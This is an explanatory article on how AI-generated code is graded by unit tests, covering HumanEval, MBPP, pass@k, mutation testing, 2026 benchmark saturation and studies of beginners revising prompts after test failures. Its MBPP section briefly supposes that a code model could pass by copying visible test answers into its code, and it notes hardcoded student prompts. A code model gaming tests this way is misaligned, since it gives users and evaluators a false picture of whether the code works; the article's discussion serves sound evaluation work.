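# Testing AI-generated code, and what test feedback teaches people to ask for

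## What happens when a person asks for code and tests check the answer?

A code model is a large language model that writes program code from a description in ordinary language. The person types a prompt, usually describing what one function should do, and the model returns the code for that function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early code model called Codex, a GPT language model trained further on public code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Codex completed single functions, while the coding agents of 2026 write, run and repair whole features, but their users still have to find out whether the code does what they wanted.

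A person can check generated code by reading it or by running it. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Chen and colleagues graded Codex this way on 164 handwritten problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a function as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They preferred this to comparing the generated text with a reference solution, because programs that look different can behave identically. They also pointed out that human developers judge code by tests. From the passes and failures they computed pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests.

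Tests used in this way measure the model's performance. If the person who wrote the prompt can see which tests failed and try again, the results are also feedback on the prompt. The cycle of prompting, generating code, running tests, reading the results and revising the prompt is a test feedback loop.

### A grocery bill in two attempts

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, give a short example of the loop, taken from their study of what students change between one prompt and the next. A student who has completed one programming course sees the signature of a function, which is the line that names the function and its inputs:

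```python
def total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax):
```

A signature can also fix the type of each input and of the result, as Mozilla's *Signature (functions)* explains, but this one gives only names. With it the student sees three tests and no written task, so the purpose of the function has to come from the examples. Here is one of them, in Python notation:

```python
basket = [['eggs', 6, 0.99],
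          ['milk', 1, 1.49],
          ['bread', 2, 3.5]]
assert total_bill(basket, 0.07) == 15.44
```

In one test, the basket holds six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each, and the total with 7% sales tax should be 15.44. Another test has the same basket without tax, and the total should be 14.43. The last test has only the bread, taxed at 50%, and the total should be 10.5.

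In the first prompt, the student explains that the inputs are a list of lists and a tax rate. The function should multiply the second item of each inner list by the third, add up the products, and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. The study's software inserts this text under the function's signature as a docstring, which is text at the start of a Python function that documents it. In *PEP 257*, the Python convention for docstrings, Goodger and van Rossum (2001) recommend that a function's docstring summarise its behaviour and document its inputs and return value. Programmers normally write docstrings for people who will use the code, but here the docstring comes first and the model writes code to fit it.

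The model in this case was code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. It received the signature and the docstring but not the tests. A function that follows the student's description to the letter looks something like this:

```python
def total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax):
    total = 0
    for item in grocery_list:
        total += item[1] * item[2]
    return total * (1 + sales_tax)
```

On paper, the basket costs 5.94 + 1.49 + 7.00 = 14.43 before tax, and 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401. The expected result is 15.44, so the test fails. The other two tests pass because their results, 14.43 and 10.5, have no more than two decimal places. The student realises from the failure that the model needs an instruction about rounding. The second prompt repeats the first word for word and adds one sentence saying that if the result has more than two decimal places, the model should "shorten it to two decimal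 places". The model's new code passes all three tests. In the sketch above, changing the last line to `return round(total * (1 + sales_tax), 2)` would be enough.

Lucchetti and colleagues define a clue as a piece of information about a function's intended behaviour that a prompt may state or omit. They list eight clues for `total_bill`, including the structure of the list, the multiplication, the tax and the rounding. The student's revision added the clue about rounding.

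The example comes from a larger set of sessions with the same software. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, describe the steps of such a session:

1. The person forms an intent.
2. The person writes a prompt that describes it.
3. The model generates code, and the person judges whether the code is right.
4. If it is wrong, the person edits the prompt and goes round again, edits the code by hand, or gives up on the model and writes the code unaided.

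Nguyen and colleagues' software, presented to students as a cartoon cow named Charlie, ran the generated function on the tests and showed the student the code and the results. The student could then edit the last prompt, but not the code. The researchers automated the judging because beginners often accept incorrect code and then move on without revising anything.

### Four things that can disagree

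Intent is the behaviour the person wants, whether or not it is written down. A specification is a written statement of that behaviour, in a prompt, examples or tests. An implementation is the code that should produce that behaviour. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. The request is underspecified because several different programs would satisfy it, and the user does not want all of them.

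The grocery example has two specifications, the prompt and the tests. The intent, the prompt, the generated code and the tests can all disagree, but a test run compares only the code with the tests. In this case, it showed only that 15.4401 did not equal 15.44. The student inferred that the prompt was at fault, which was reasonable because it didn't mention rounding. The failed test had exposed a mismatch between the prompt and the tests.

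The student would have seen the same wrong number if the prompt had asked for rounding and the model had left it out. Adding more words would then have been a poor response. A code model can return a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence about the prompt. In *STUDENTEVAL*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took one student's description of a function that capitalises every other letter, repeatedly generated code from it with StarCoderBase, an open code model, and got at least seven functions that behaved differently from one another. The description had passed on the student's first attempt, partly by luck.

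Passing the tests also leaves much unchecked. "Shorten" can mean rounding to the nearest cent or cutting off the extra digits, and both turn 15.4401 into 15.44. Both versions pass the other two tests as well. A test with a single egg would distinguish them, because 0.99 with 7% tax is 1.0593, which becomes 1.06 after rounding and 1.05 after cutting off. The tests don't check when the function rounds, either. If it rounds the taxed price of each line of the bill and then adds up the lines, it gets 6.36 + 1.59 + 7.49, which is again 15.44. But if the list contains only two separate entries for milk at 1.49, rounding at the end gives 3.19 and rounding line by line gives 3.18. The difference would matter to a shop, but both versions pass all three tests.

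The tests can also be wrong. Suppose bread is exempt from sales tax where the shop is, and whoever wrote the tests forgot this. The prompt, the code and the tests could all agree, and the customer would still pay too much. Running the tests could not reveal the mistake, because the exemption appears in none of the three. Lahiri says a specification has no "oracle" other than the user, meaning that only the user can supply the right answer to check it against.

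Unusually, the student with the grocery bill had no shop and no wishes of their own about the bill. Nguyen and colleagues presented the tasks as examples so that students would describe the function in their own words instead of copying an expert's description. The student therefore had to work out the intent from the tests. They could misread it, and the tests could be unclear (a pilot study found one problem with ambiguous tests, which the researchers changed), but a student could hardly object that the tests specified the wrong function. Nguyen and colleagues therefore counted code as correct if it passed the tests on the screen. Someone who wants a program for their own purpose has no guarantee that code that passes the tests does what they want.

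### A grade and a lesson

Babe and colleagues, who describe how the set of problems was created, used the tests both to help students understand each problem and to ensure that the generated code was correct. These purposes can conflict. A few short examples are best for a student who must guess what a function does, but grading the code takes many, including awkward ones such as an empty basket or a price that ends in half a cent. Babe and colleagues settled on three or four tests per problem, enough to run every line of a correct solution but simple enough for someone with one programming course. Running every line is a modest standard, though, because all three grocery tests run the line that shortens the bill to two decimals, whether it rounds or cuts off the extra digits.

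Showing the tests creates another problem. A visible test is one the prompt writer or the model can see, while a hidden test is used only for grading. (The same test can be visible to one and hidden from the other, as the grocery tests were visible to the student and hidden from the model.) Someone who can see the expected answers can copy them into the prompt. Lucchetti and colleagues found prompts that passed this way, with hardcoded answers that worked only for the test inputs. Such a pass is no evidence that the student can describe the function. Yet with hidden tests alone, the student in the grocery example would have had no 15.44 to compare with 15.4401, and no reason to think of rounding.

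A common compromise is to split the tests into visible and hidden sets. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) presents a method for building AI agents in which a component called PromptSmith works from failures on the visible tests, which make up 40% to 70% of the total. The rest stay hidden for reporting. In production use, any hidden test that fails joins the visible set and the process starts again. The failure can then guide a repair, but a later pass on that test no longer measures performance on unseen cases.

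*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed the hidden ones. Further rounds of feedback do not necessarily help. In one setting with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the initial programs for all 55 cases passed the visible tests, so the feedback step made no revisions, even though five of those programs failed the hidden tests.

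### Who reads the failure

The loop in the grocery example depends on a person to read the test results and revise the prompt. Most of the direct evidence about how people learn from test feedback comes from this setup, but professional programmers no longer usually work this way.

The system can instead ask the person questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues built TiCoder to do this (*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). From the person's prompt, a model generates several candidate functions and several possible tests. The system runs the tests on all the candidates, picks a test that splits them as evenly as possible, and asks the person whether it matches what they want. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. If some candidates for `total_bill` rounded and others truncated, a question about the single egg would separate them and reveal the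 ambiguity of "shorten" before anyone saw a failed test. People using TiCoder don't have to think of which cases to ask about, but they still have to know what the code should do in them.

The model can also read the failures and revise its own code. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, advise users to supply a pass-or-fail check, such as a set of tests. Claude then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Without a check, the user has to notice every mistake. Lahiri describes users of such tools as shifting from authors to supervisors, and sometimes to consumers who never look at the code.

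An agent with access to the three grocery tests could compare 15.4401 with 15.44 and add the rounding without another prompt from the student. The student would get working code sooner but might never find out that the description had left something out, and it would still be unclear whether the code should round or cut off extra digits. If nobody supplies tests, an agent can write its own, but these are a weaker check. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

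## How do unit tests turn a generated function into a score?

The usual procedure for scoring a code model comes from HumanEval, the set of problems on which Chen and colleagues graded Codex.

### From prompt to verdict

Each HumanEval problem consists of a function signature, a docstring, a correct solution and several tests. The evaluation software joins a short header, the signature and the docstring into a prompt. The docstring usually includes a few example inputs and outputs, but the prompt leaves out the solution and the grading tests. The model then writes the body of the function piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random. Codex would otherwise finish the function and start another, so the software stops it when an unindented line begins with a word such as `def`, `class` or `print`.

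The next step is to run the code, which carries some risk because generated programs are often wrong and occasionally harmful, and one could delete files. Chen and colleagues therefore used a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program cannot alter the host machine or reach the network. Their sandbox used gVisor, which gives the program emulated resources in place of the machine's own.

A program may also never finish, so the testing software needs a time limit. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), which runs HumanEval in separate Python processes, allows 15 seconds per test. Chen and colleagues allowed 3 seconds when they tested Codex on APPS, a collection of problems mostly from programming contests. They generated 1,000 programs for each of the hardest problems, and for 3.23% of these problems at least one program passed in time. Counting slow programs would have raised the figure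 to 5.85%. A time limit therefore adds a requirement that the prompt may not mention.

If a function must pass every test, the student's first `total_bill` function, which passed two out of three, scores the same as one that crashes immediately. The paper that introduced APPS also reported the percentage of individual tests passed, because so few programs passed them all. Chen and colleagues counted only programs that passed every test.

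The other standard set from 2021 is Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google assembled for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote 974 short tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a solution and three tests. The prompt includes the same three tests that grade the result, so a model could in principle pass by copying the expected answers into its code. Austin and colleagues checked for this with tests the model had not seen, and most solutions still worked, with occasional exceptions. They also edited some tasks by hand to remove ambiguities and odd function signatures. On 100 tasks tried in both versions, the model's score rose from 63% to 79%, so the original score partly reflected how well the tasks were written.

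### Why execution replaced text similarity

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. It suits code badly. Suppose the reference solution for `total_bill` is the loop from the grocery example with `round` in its last line. Deleting `round` leaves the text almost unchanged and makes the function wrong. This version looks quite different from the loop and is right:

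```python
def total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax):
    return round(sum(n * p for _, n, p in grocery_list)
                 * (1 + sales_tax), 2)
```

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the programs that their largest Codex model had written for HumanEval, then compared those that passed the unit tests with those that failed. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The researchers concluded that a better BLEU score might not mean more working programs.

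Text similarity still has a minor role. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains models to write code in several programming languages, uses test results as its main measure. It also uses CodeBLEU, a text-similarity measure that compares the structure of the two programs as well, but not to decide which model is best. It adds CodeBLEU because pass-or-fail results are hard to interpret early in training, when nearly everything fails.

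Unit tests can grade code automatically, but there is no equivalent for descriptions of code. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings for existing code, and they had to grade 1,640 of its docstrings by hand. They accepted those that specified the code accurately and uniquely. One common fault was leaving out an important detail, such as an instruction to give the answer to two decimal places. A person who prompts a code model also has to specify code in words, but the tests grade only the code that the model produces.

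### Measuring the tests

A pass is worth only as much as the tests behind it. Line coverage is the share of a function's lines that run at least once during testing. Take a function with three lines in its body:

```python
def fare(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The test `fare(8) == 5` runs the first two lines of the body and never reaches the third, so coverage is 67%. Adding `fare(30) == 10` raises coverage to 100%, but neither test checks what a twelve-year-old pays.

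Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes small changes to a correct function, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the change. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests detect. Here are five mutants of `fare` with the two tests above:

| Change | `fare(8)` | `fare(30)` | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
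| `<` becomes `>` | 10 | 5 | yes |
| `5` becomes `6` | 6 | 10 | yes |
| `10` becomes `11` | 5 | 11 | yes |
| `<` becomes `<=` | 5 | 10 | no |
| `12` becomes `13` | 5 | 10 | no |

The mutation score is 60%, although coverage is complete. A third test, `fare(12) == 10`, detects the last two mutants and raises the score to 100%. Some mutants are undetectable because they behave the same as the original function. For example, `age <= 11` is equivalent to `age < 12` if ages are whole numbers.

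Babe and colleagues used both line coverage and mutation testing to check the tests their students saw. When a mutation score fell below 90%, either the tool had produced no mutants or a surviving mutant was a correct program. However, both measures start from a correct solution, and mutation testing tries only the changes the tool is built to make. Common tools alter operators and constants, and would probably not replace rounding with truncation.

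Another approach is to add tests, as HumanEval+ and MBPP+ do for the two 2021 benchmarks. According to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HumanEval+ has on average 754 more tests per problem than the original. MBPP+ keeps 378 tasks, repairs some of the descriptions, and adds about 104 tests to each task.

### From passes to pass@k

For a given prompt, pass@1 is the probability p that a generated program is correct. The probability that k independent programs all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they estimate it from a limited number of samples.

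Generating k programs and noting whether any of them passed would give an estimate, but a very noisy one. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n instead, count the c programs that pass, and ask how often a random choice of k programs from those n would include a correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

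**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

If 3 of 10 sampled programs are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. If fewer than k programs failed, every set of k programs includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

Because we draw the five programs without replacement, each failure drawn leaves fewer behind. The chance of five failures in a row is therefore 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, about 0.083. Putting 0.3 into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5, about 0.832. That would be right if we put each program back before choosing the next, but then the same failure could turn up repeatedly, and the chance of five failures would be about 0.168.

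This doesn't yet show which estimate is better. The estimate of 0.832 would be exactly right if p were 0.3, but 0.3 is only an estimate from ten samples, and another ten might include one correct program or five. We should judge a formula by whether it is right on average over all the results that could have come up. We can check this by hand when p = 0.5, with two samples and k = 2. The true pass@2 is then 0.75.

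| Correct programs out of 2 | Chance of this result | Estimate with replacement | Estimate without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

On average, the naive formula underestimates pass@k, while the other formula gives exactly the true value. With p = 0.3 and ten samples, the naive estimate of pass@5 averages 0.760, but the true value is 0.832.

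The probability that every program in a particular set of k fails is (1 − p)^k. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all such sets in which every program fails, so its average is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result from the binomial distribution. They also found that the naive formula still has a small error even when n is more than five times k, so two research groups that took different numbers of samples could not fairly compare their naive scores. They used 200 samples per problem, and *CodeForge-MA* still gives their formula as its main measure in 2026.

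A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, so it can hide large differences between them. On three HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues show as examples, the largest Codex model's chances of success on one try were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 0.36. With 100 tries, the model is almost certain to produce a correct program for each of the first two problems and has a 39% chance on the third, so the average rises to about 0.80. Over the whole benchmark, the same model's score rose from 28.8% at pass@1 to 72.3% at pass@100.

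A high pass@100 is of limited use to someone without tests, because they still need a way to pick out the correct program. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the program the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the grading tests solved 77.5%. Austin and colleagues' best result on MBPP without further training, 59.6%, also counts a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed, so it is not comparable with Codex's 28.8%.

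### How little one run reveals

A user typically sees one program per prompt. Suppose the old prompt produces correct code 40% of the time and the edited prompt 60%. That would be a substantial improvement, but the edited prompt is only 1.5 times as likely to produce a pass as the old prompt resubmitted unchanged.

Someone who thought it equally likely that the edit had raised the rate to 60% or left it at 40% should put the chance of an improvement at 60% after one pass, or 40% after one failure. Even 20 runs of the new prompt, with the 12 passes and 8 failures expected from a real improvement, favour an improvement by only about five to one. Running each prompt once and comparing the results does no better. If the edit had raised the rate, the new prompt would pass and the old one fail 36% of the time, the reverse would happen 16% of the time, and the results would be the same 48% of the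 time.

The effect of a prompt edit is easier to see when it is large. If the model rounds a grocery bill 2% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention rounding and 60% of the time when it does, mentioning it makes a pass 30 times as likely. A function's wrong output can also be more helpful than the pass/fail result, as the extra digits were in the grocery example.

With 200 samples, the usual error in an estimated pass rate of 40% is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 60%. But few people would wait for 200 programs, and even researchers can find them expensive. Nguyen and colleagues had collected more than 2,000 prompts from their students, so the standard procedure of generating 200 programs per prompt required more than 400,000 programs. They considered this too costly with Codex, the model the students had used, so they ran the prompts through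 StarCoder, an open model of nearly the same ability. Their pass@1 figures are steadier than the results the students saw, but they measure how StarCoder responds to the prompts rather than how Codex does.

### Three ways to count a person's successes

Studies of people need measures that pass@k does not supply, because a person writes several prompts for the same problem and decides when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three:

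- The success rate is the share of all attempts that produced working code.
- The eventual success rate is the share of problems on which the last attempt produced working code.
- Pass@1 estimates how often a given prompt would work if the person submitted it again and again.

If a student solves one problem on the fourth attempt and gives up on another after a single failure, the success rate is 20%, because one of the five attempts worked. The eventual success rate is 50%, because one of the two problems was solved. Nguyen and colleagues' students averaged 24% and 57% on these measures. The eventual success rate is higher because it doesn't count failed attempts that come before a solution.

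Neither rate shows by itself that prompts improved. If a student submitted the same prompt up to five times, with a 40% chance of passing each time, they would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one pass. Their eventual success rate would be high even if they had learned nothing about prompting. To measure whether the wording improved, researchers have to compare the pass@1 of earlier and later prompts on the same model. The eventual success rate is still the right measure for someone who mainly wants to know whether they will end up with working code.

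### Which tests still separate models in late 2026

HumanEval was hard when it appeared in 2021, when the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample each. Nguyen and colleagues cite 67% for GPT-4. *Stable-DiffCoder* (January 2026) calls HumanEval and MBPP saturated, meaning that strong models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart, so it added MHPP, a set of harder Python problems.

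The old problems still reveal differences between small models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their pass@1 ranged from 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+. Models of this size still fail often enough on short functions for researchers to study why.

Top models have also reached or come close to the maximum score on other small coding tasks. *SvelteBench Visualization*, a leaderboard for code that uses the web framework Svelte, lists 39 models tied at a pass@1 of 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra has 98.9% and so ranks below the much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but this reflects the benchmark's ceiling more than either model's ability. Contest problems took longer to saturate. LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems, and the *LiveCodeBench* page from Vals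 AI, a company that evaluates models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first in September 2026 with 90.52%, about one point ahead of the second- and third-place models. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated.

Researchers have responded by testing larger pieces of work. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) traces the move from isolated functions to functions that depend on a surrounding codebase, then to changes across a whole repository, the set of files that makes up a software project. The best-known repository-level benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its change must pass both the tests that failed before the fix and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. As with HumanEval, a problem counts as unsolved if any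 test fails.

This kind of benchmark has also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 expert-checked problems. The best score had reached 80.9%, many of the remaining problems had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume and a second score on any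 cleaner subset of the tasks.

Two newer repository-level benchmarks do separate the leading models. For one of them, described in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from companies so that the solutions would not be on the public internet. It tested eight combinations of model and agent software. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, solved the task in 38.8% of its runs. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and its 640 runs come to eight per task for each combination. Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but a different ten tasks could still change the ranking.

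The other is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). In its October results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Kimi K3 17.7%. The same four had scored between 44.2% and 54.6% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition sells a competing coding agent, Devin, so its rankings call for some caution, although its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%.

FrontierCode now scores each solution against a list of criteria instead of simply counting passed tests. Open-source developers wrote the criteria for each task. A solution must meet some of them to score anything at all, and the rest add up to a weighted total. The criteria cover correct behaviour as well as design, such as reusing code that the project already has. Cognition says it made the change because models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. The tasks therefore leave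 some requirements unstated and test whether the model can infer them from the request and the existing code. For example, one prompt describes a bug in one place, and the solution must also fix the same bug in a similar piece of code that the prompt does not mention.

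## What do beginners do when tests tell them that a prompt has failed?

The student with the grocery bill was one of 120 whom Nguyen and colleagues observed between March and July 2023. They recruited 40 students each from Northeastern University, Oberlin College and Wellesley College in the United States. All had taken an introductory programming course in Python and had not completed another. In a 75-minute session over Zoom, each student practised on three problems and then attempted eight more, with a limit of five minutes on each of the last four. The students then completed a survey and an interview about their methods.

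### Isolating the prompt

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to study only how students write and edit prompts, so students either didn't have to do the other steps of the loop or had easier versions of them.

The researchers chose 48 problems, six from each of eight topics, and adapted most of them from the colleges' own courses. The students could probably have programmed the solutions themselves, so a failure was more likely to come from the description than from the programming. Twenty students attempted each problem. To check that the problems needed a description, the researchers gave Codex only the function signatures, and it passed the tests about 5% of the time on average. To check that a good description would work, one of the researchers wrote a successful prompt for every problem. One problem that hardly needed a description was `exp`, a function that raises each number in a list to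 a given power. Codex solved it from the signature alone 92.5% of the time, so although 85% of students succeeded on it, their prompts may have contributed little.

The students were given input and output examples, so they had no written task description to copy. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study of school students in which up to 49% of the submissions on harder topics were copies of the expert's description.

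Using tests to judge the code was a worthwhile precaution. At the end of each problem, the students also said whether the final code was correct, and they approved about 50 programs that had failed the tests shown on their screens.

Students could not edit the code, so they had to return to the prompt after every failure. Otherwise, a student who knew Python could have added `round` to the grocery function and moved on. The software also put the previous prompt back in the text box, which made editing easier but may have encouraged students to add to an old description when starting again would have been better.

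### Many attempts, uneven results

The low success rates, 24% of attempts and 57% of problems, did not come from a lack of effort. In 153 cases a student needed three or more attempts at a problem, and one student succeeded only after 32. Another gave up after 26 attempts at a function called `laugh`, which turns a number into a string of shrinking laughs:

```python
assert laugh(3) == 'haaa haa ha'
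```

Twenty students submitted 120 prompts for `laugh`, and only two of them solved it. Nguyen and colleagues read the 20 first descriptions and found only one serious misunderstanding of the task. That count may be slightly low, since another student asked for "the number of laughs in a string", which is a different function. Even so, most students had seen the pattern but could not describe it in a way that produced working code.

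Success rates ranged from 33% on sorting problems and 43% on problems with dictionaries (Python's tables of keys and values) to 73% on conditionals and 74% on strings. The time limit may explain some of this. The four topics with a limit, which included sorting and dictionaries, averaged about 50%, compared with 65% for the other four. In the researchers' statistical analysis, only sorting differed reliably from the average. The students also judged difficulty poorly. They most often named mathematics as the easiest topic, although they solved only 54% of those problems, and nested data as the hardest, although they solved 68%.

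Earlier programming experience made some difference. About a third of the students had never programmed outside their one course, and their prompts had an average pass@1 of 17%, compared with 24% for the rest. Prompts by first-generation college students also averaged 17%, compared with 23% for the others. Mathematics courses, type of high school and the language spoken at home made no reliable difference.

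These two gaps are less certain than they look. If the groups did not really differ, a gap as large as the one for experience would appear by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the gap for family background about 4% of the time. The researchers made six such comparisons, which raised the odds of finding at least one gap like these by chance. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a figure below 0.8%, and neither gap meets that threshold.

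### More detail, and the right keywords

After a failure, students mostly added words. In the interviews, 48 of the 120 said they had added detail, while only five mentioned reordering a prompt and four mentioned removing something. The prompts also got longer. When a student succeeded after at least one failure, the final prompt was on average 9.44 words longer than the first and 5.36 words longer than the one just before it. The changes in length varied widely, and these averages exclude students who added words and still failed.

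Sometimes the missing detail was obvious once the student saw the result. One student had forgotten to capitalize "Aspen" and corrected it. Others had to search for the cause. Thirty students said they looked first at the tests, 29 looked first at the generated code, and eight considered the two together. Students who could read the code could use it to find out why an answer was wrong, but Codex sometimes used parts of Python that their course had not covered.

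Another 21 students said they added programming language to their descriptions, which fits what many students believed about the model. When the researchers asked how Charlie, the cartoon cow, worked, 46 students described a system that looks for keywords. Sixteen of these imagined something like a dictionary or database, in which the right word retrieves the right piece of code. Another 13 thought it worked through the prompt line by line.

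Codex generates code from the whole prompt and has no table of keywords to consult. The students' belief that it looked up keywords was still reasonable, because technical words did sometimes change the code in the expected way. But the belief could lead them to try another word for the same thing when the prompt had left out part of what the function should do. It also did not explain why an unchanged prompt could produce different code.

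The 19 students who compared Charlie to ChatGPT, Copilot or Codex did slightly better than the others, averaging 0.27 against 0.22. They may have had more experience with such systems, so the difference does not show that a correct explanation would have helped the other students.

Students disagreed about how to change their prompts. By the end of the session, 35 described their prompts as more detailed and 31 as more technical, but 16 had moved towards shorter prompts and 11 towards more everyday language. One student who had adopted technical terms admitted that "there wasn't really any evidence behind that".

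### When the code changes and the prompt does not

Because Codex's output varied, students could not always tell what an edit had done. Nguyen and colleagues counted 107 cases in which a student submitted the same prompt more than once. In 86 of them, Codex wrote a substantially different function. Resubmitting an unchanged prompt produced code that passed the tests eight times. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?"

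Students also often edited a prompt and got exactly the same wrong program back from Codex. This happened in 104 submissions, involving 72 of the 120 students and 36 of the 48 problems.

The paper describes those 104 submissions as "11% of total", which probably means that a repeated program appeared in about one in nine pairings of a student with a problem. With 120 students and eight problems each, there were 960 pairings, and 104 is 10.8% of 960. The total cannot be all submissions, because the paper gives 107 resubmissions as 4.2% and 196 programs with syntax errors as 5.5%. Those figures imply totals of about 2,550 and 3,560, of which 104 would be only 4% and 3%.

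Students abandoned 340 problems, 70 of them (about a fifth) after editing the prompt and receiving the same code again. If the 104 cases are pairings and include those 70, students gave up in two-thirds of them, compared with 35% of all pairings. Hard problems could lead to both repeated code and giving up, so the repetition may not have made students give up. But students could learn little from it, since the new prompt had failed in the same way as the old one. Lucchetti and colleagues later examined whether such edits had added any information to the prompts.

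Some failures had little to do with the description. Of the 196 programs that Python could not run because of syntax errors, 88 contained a complete function followed by the start of more, unfinished code. The researchers attribute these to a compromise in how much text their software requested from Codex. In another 81, Codex reached its output limit before completing a function. Students gave up after 44 of the 196 errors. The software reported these errors like any other failure, so beginners had no reason to suspect its settings.

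### What StudentEval adds

Babe and colleagues turned the prompts of 80 of these students into StudentEval, a benchmark of 1,749 prompts for the 48 problems. It has at least 14 student descriptions of each problem, while HumanEval and most other benchmarks have one expert description. Researchers can therefore use StudentEval to measure how much a model's success depends on who wrote the prompt.

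The researchers sorted the prompts into four subsets by whether a prompt was a student's first or last for a problem and whether it passed. A student's only prompt for a problem counts as a first one. The table also shows each subset's average pass@1 with two open models from 2023, StarCoderBase, which has 15.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama.

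| Subset | Prompts | Average words | StarCoderBase | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Failure | 450 | 28.8 | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| First Success | 187 | 28.8 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Last Failure | 205 | 35.9 | 7.7% | 11.7% |
| Last Success | 185 | 37.8 | 51.7% | 64.7% |

Of 637 first prompts, 187 (29%) passed and 450 failed. In 60 of the failed cases, the student stopped. In the other 390, the student tried again, and 185 of these (47%) ended in a pass. The 722 prompts that belong to no subset are failures from the middle of a sequence, neither the student's first prompt nor the last.

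Longer prompts were not necessarily better. First prompts that passed and first prompts that failed had the same average length. The last prompts of students who gave up were about seven words longer than the average first failure, but no more likely to work. These students may have faced harder problems, so the comparison does not show that the extra words were useless. Still, a student could add detail after seeing test results and end with a prompt that almost never worked.

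The pass rates also help to separate luck from prompt quality. Students' prompts varied so widely that one run was better evidence of a prompt's quality than it would be if the choice were between two prompts with pass rates of 40% and 60%. Prompts that had failed with Codex on the first attempt passed 8.7% of the time with StarCoderBase, while those that had passed on the first attempt did so 65.3% of the time. So in most cases, a student who saw a failure was right to think that the prompt needed work.

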